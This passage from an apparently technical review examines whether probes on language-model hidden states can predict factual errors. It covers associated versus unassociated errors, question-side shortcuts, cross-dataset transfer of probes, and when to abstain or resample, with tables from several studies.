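Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After fine-tuning to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new prompts of that kind but only 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so it was no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers. Fine-tuning on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

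Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall, not truth. They don't reflect recall alone, since the best probe still scored clearly above chance on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). That probe read only the last layer, while several earlier studies found correctness easier to read in the middle layers. A probe on the middle layers might detect more associated errors, though probably still far fewer than unassociated ones.

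### Why a memory of associations produces such errors

The key-value account predicts this result. A neuron's coefficient depends on how well the hidden state matches its key, not on whether the value it adds is true. During training, a model learns which words tend to appear together, and "Obama" and "Chicago" appear together in many true sentences.

A probe that measures the strength of recall can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that is recalled equally strongly. Suppose that information about Obama adds 4 to the score of "Chicago" and 3 to "Honolulu", and that the relation "born in the city of" adds 2 to every city. "Chicago" then scores 6 and "Honolulu" 5. If these were the only tokens, the model would give "Chicago", the wrong answer, a probability of 0.73. A model with the two associations swapped would give "Honolulu", the correct answer, the same probability. In both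 cases the subject is equally familiar, the recall is equally strong and the output entropy is identical.

In a guess, every city gets only the relation's score of 2, so the probability spreads over many cities, as it did for unassociated errors.

A probe would need some other evidence in the hidden state to detect that "Chicago" is false. The model may have stored a link between Obama and Hawaii that weakly conflicts with its answer, or associations from birth records may affect the hidden state differently from associations through work or residence. Either could explain why the AUROC is above 0.5, but Cheang and colleagues tested neither.

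### Cues in the question

A probe can also predict a model's errors without detecting anything about recall. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the topic predicts whether its answer will be correct. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open-ended ones. Some datasets accept only one of several right answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, and a probe can learn which topics have this problem.

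To measure such cues, Seo and colleagues turned the questions into vectors with a small sentence encoder, which has 22.7 million parameters and presumably stores few facts. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier reached AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets without using LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states.

It did best on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the training and test questions came from different domains, which prevents a classifier from simply learning which domains the model is good at. The table compares the two versions.

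| Predictor, LLaMA-3-8B on ParaRel | Same domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Output probability | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| Output probability, when asked for a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Probe combined with the one-word probability | 0.890 | 0.761 |

When the probe is tested on the same domains it was trained on, the question alone accounts for about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing (0.326 of 0.388). That share falls to just over a third in new domains. The hidden state therefore adds more beyond the question in new domains (0.128, compared with 0.062), although the probe performs much worse overall. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with the probe's AUROC falling from 0.899 to 0.687.

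In new domains, the probability of a one-word answer was a better predictor than thousands of hidden-state entries. Asking for one word probably helps because the first token is then part of the answer rather than an opening such as "The".

On a dataset of longer explanations, the probe's lead over the question-only classifier shrank from 0.153 to 0.067 when the domains changed. Removing shortcuts therefore doesn't always increase what the hidden state adds.

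Seo and colleagues interpret the hidden state's lead over the question as the model's awareness of itself. This is too simple, because the lead measures only what the hidden state adds to the information in the question, and that information can overlap with the model's recall. If the question and the model's recall each predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80 and their predictions always agreed, the lead would be zero even though the hidden state contained a good signal of recall.

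Cues in the question can also be useful. If a company's users ask about the same topics every month, it helps to know that the model is bad at one of them, but relying on this is risky because the topics can change. The cues also can't explain everything, because different models fail on different questions. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found such differences and recommend building a separate training set for each model's detector.

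### Probes on new kinds of data

Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several distinct types of uncertainty. They trained a probe on each of their 16 datasets and tested it on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most probes did well on their own dataset but came close to guessing elsewhere, and the probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. If the probes detected a general state of not knowing, one trained on trivia should also work on science questions.

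However, probes often transferred between the three sets of mathematics problems and between sets of factual questions. Instruction tuning improved transfer, as did training the model with a special token for "I don't know". Larger models had no clear advantage.

The angle between the probes' weight vectors is weak evidence that they measure separate types of uncertainty. If every hidden state contained the same confidence signal $s$ twice, as $(s,s)$, probes with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would be perpendicular but give identical scores. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, probes trained on different data could easily use different copies of one signal.

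Poor transfer is better evidence, but Cohen and colleagues measured it by accuracy, so some failures may come from a shifted cut-off rather than a poor ranking. The reported transfer results for these two models also come from layers 26 and 27, well above the layers where the probes worked best on average.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), a larger comparison, used AUROC and still found poor transfer. It compared 19 sets of internal features on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using seven datasets of open-ended, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table shows three of the feature sets, each read by a linear probe.

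| Features | Same dataset (five models) | New dataset, same format (Qwen3-8B) | New format (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The left column averages over five models, so its differences from the other two columns are approximate. The drop from 0.792 to 0.603 occurred within a single model.

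Internal variance did worst on familiar data but best on a new format. It consists of only three numbers, the entropy of the output and two measures of disagreement between layers. One of these measures is

$$1-\left\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h^{(\ell)}}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|}\right\|,$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is averaged over the tokens of the answer. It is 0 if the hidden states of all layers point in the same direction, and 0.29 if half of them point in one direction and half at right angles to it. With only three inputs, a probe has few ways to pick up the peculiarities of one dataset. Probes with more layers also tended to transfer worse than linear ones. On Gemma-3-12B the broad pattern was similar, but the ranking of individual features changed a lot.

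Srey and colleagues then had the models write passages about people, cities, films and other topics, and split the passages into single claims. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B's last hidden state, trained on 256 claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.782 on claims from the same collection and an average of 0.620 across eight others. Part of this drop may come from the grading, because the grader had reference texts only for the original biographies. But the entropy of the output, which needs no training, reached 0.682 on the same eight collections, and the best features trained on the seven benchmarks reached 0.687. Outside the training data, then, using the model's internal state gave almost no advantage over using its output. The best trained and untrained methods also performed similarly on Gemma and Llama.

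A probe didn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. When Qwen3-4B processed the passages written by Qwen3-8B, a combination of three benchmark-trained probes on Qwen3-4B's internal features reached 0.694, compared with 0.673 for the same combination on Qwen3-8B's own features. With Gemma-3-12B as the reader, the combination reached only 0.623. At least in the first case, the probes must be detecting something about the claims that another model can recognise, such as their plausibility, rather than relying only on whether the writer recalled the fact.

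Poor labels add another dataset-specific signal. On 100 answers to science questions, ROUGE-L, a common score based on matching words, agreed with a human grader only 55% of the time, while a language model grader agreed 94% of the time. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels would partly learn which phrasings score well.

The best argument for probes is that they work well on the kind of data they were trained on, and retraining them takes little labelled data. On TriviaQA, Dakhmouche and colleagues' sparse probe beat semantic entropy in all four of their models, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance on one dataset. A team that can label a few hundred of its own questions may not need a probe that transfers to other kinds of data, but it does need to notice when its users start asking different questions.

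### Stored facts that do not reach the answer

Simhi and colleagues distinguish wrong answers a model gives when its parameters don't hold the correct answer (HK−) from those it gives when they do (HK+). They found that HK+ errors are common across models and datasets, and report that telling the two types apart helps reduce errors.

This distinction is separate from the one between associated and unassociated errors. A model that answers "Chicago" may also have stored "Honolulu", with a slightly lower score, or it may have stored no birthplace at all. Cheang and colleagues' test can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much the answer depends on the subject, not what else the model has stored.

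*Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, compares the factual knowledge a model encodes internally with what it expresses in its outputs. It applies the same definition of knowledge to both, and the definition doesn't depend on a single generated answer. The models consistently encoded more knowledge than they expressed, though the size of the gap varied. In the extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly by this definition but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

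In an independent example, Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuned models contained facts that didn't reach their output, but training had damaged those models, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary ones.

One objection is that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Many people who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan would pick it from a list. An internal measure that scores supplied candidate answers may therefore indicate knowledge that the model could never use to answer an open question. The reply is that recognition also requires information in the weights, and a better way of generating answers might use it. Both points can be true. In practice, a confidence scorer can choose the right answer only if it is among the candidates.

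### Abstaining or asking again

When a confidence score is low, a system can decline to answer, look the fact up, or ask the model again. The best choice depends on why the score is low, which the score alone doesn't show.

A model might answer two questions, A and B, correctly 30% of the time each. A perfectly calibrated score would be 0.3 for both, even if the other 70% of the model's answers are spread evenly over seven wrong answers on question A and are all the same wrong answer on question B.

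| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.97 | 0.61 |
| Result of asking many times and taking the most common answer | usually right | almost always wrong |

For question B, taking the majority of five answers lowers the chance of being right from 30% to 16%. The model has some access to the right answer to both questions, but asking repeatedly and taking the majority helps only with question A. Confidence and semantic entropy together can distinguish the two questions, but confidence alone can't.

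If the model has stored nothing relevant, sampling again only produces more guesses, so it should abstain or search for documents. Low readings at the subject's tokens are a fairly good sign of this, given the AUROC of 0.91 for unassociated errors. High readings are a less reliable sign that the model has the requested fact, because it can know a lot about a subject and still lack that fact.

Even when a model encodes the right answer internally, sampling it repeatedly isn't always worthwhile. If the probability of generating the right answer is 0.0005, 100 samples will include it about 5% of the time and 1,000 samples about 39% of the time. When the right answer does appear, the system still has to pick it out from the other samples. Looking the fact up would usually take less computation.

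Strong false associations are the most difficult case because the score tends to be high, which leads the system to answer. In Liang and colleagues' tests, hidden states helped most on confident errors, which suggests that a probe can catch some of these cases. Cheang and colleagues recommend combining internal readings with retrieval or fact-checking. Errors from strong false associations are concentrated among popular subjects, so checking only questions about obscure people would miss most of them.

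### Models and tasks tested

The evidence comes from open models, most of them with at most 14 billion parameters.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | 7–8 billion | Parents, spouses and birth dates |
| Seo and colleagues | 8 and 70 billion | Short factual questions, some long explanations |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1–14 billion | 16 datasets, including mathematics and programming |
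| Srey and colleagues | 4–12 billion | Seven short-answer datasets, claims in longer texts |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | 3–8 billion | Trivia, multiple choice |

The similar results on question cues in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models are the only evidence here that a criticism also applies to a much larger model. The results on associated errors come from two models and four relations, and those relations may differ in difficulty, which could itself affect how well a probe performs.

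None of these studies covers a model that reasons at length before answering. Srey and colleagues came closest by asking Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B for either one sentence of reasoning or a step-by-step solution, but they switched off the models' built-in thinking mode. On multiple-choice questions, probes generally did worst after one sentence of reasoning and partly recovered after longer reasoning. On harder mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the performance of probes that read its internal states.

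Seo and colleagues restrict their conclusions to quick recall. Cheang and colleagues also exclude reasoning models, but they point to other work that has begun to examine those models' internal states. A long chain of reasoning could bring up a second fact that contradicts a false association, which would give a probe evidence it lacks when the model answers immediately. The chain could also repeat the false association until later steps depend on it.
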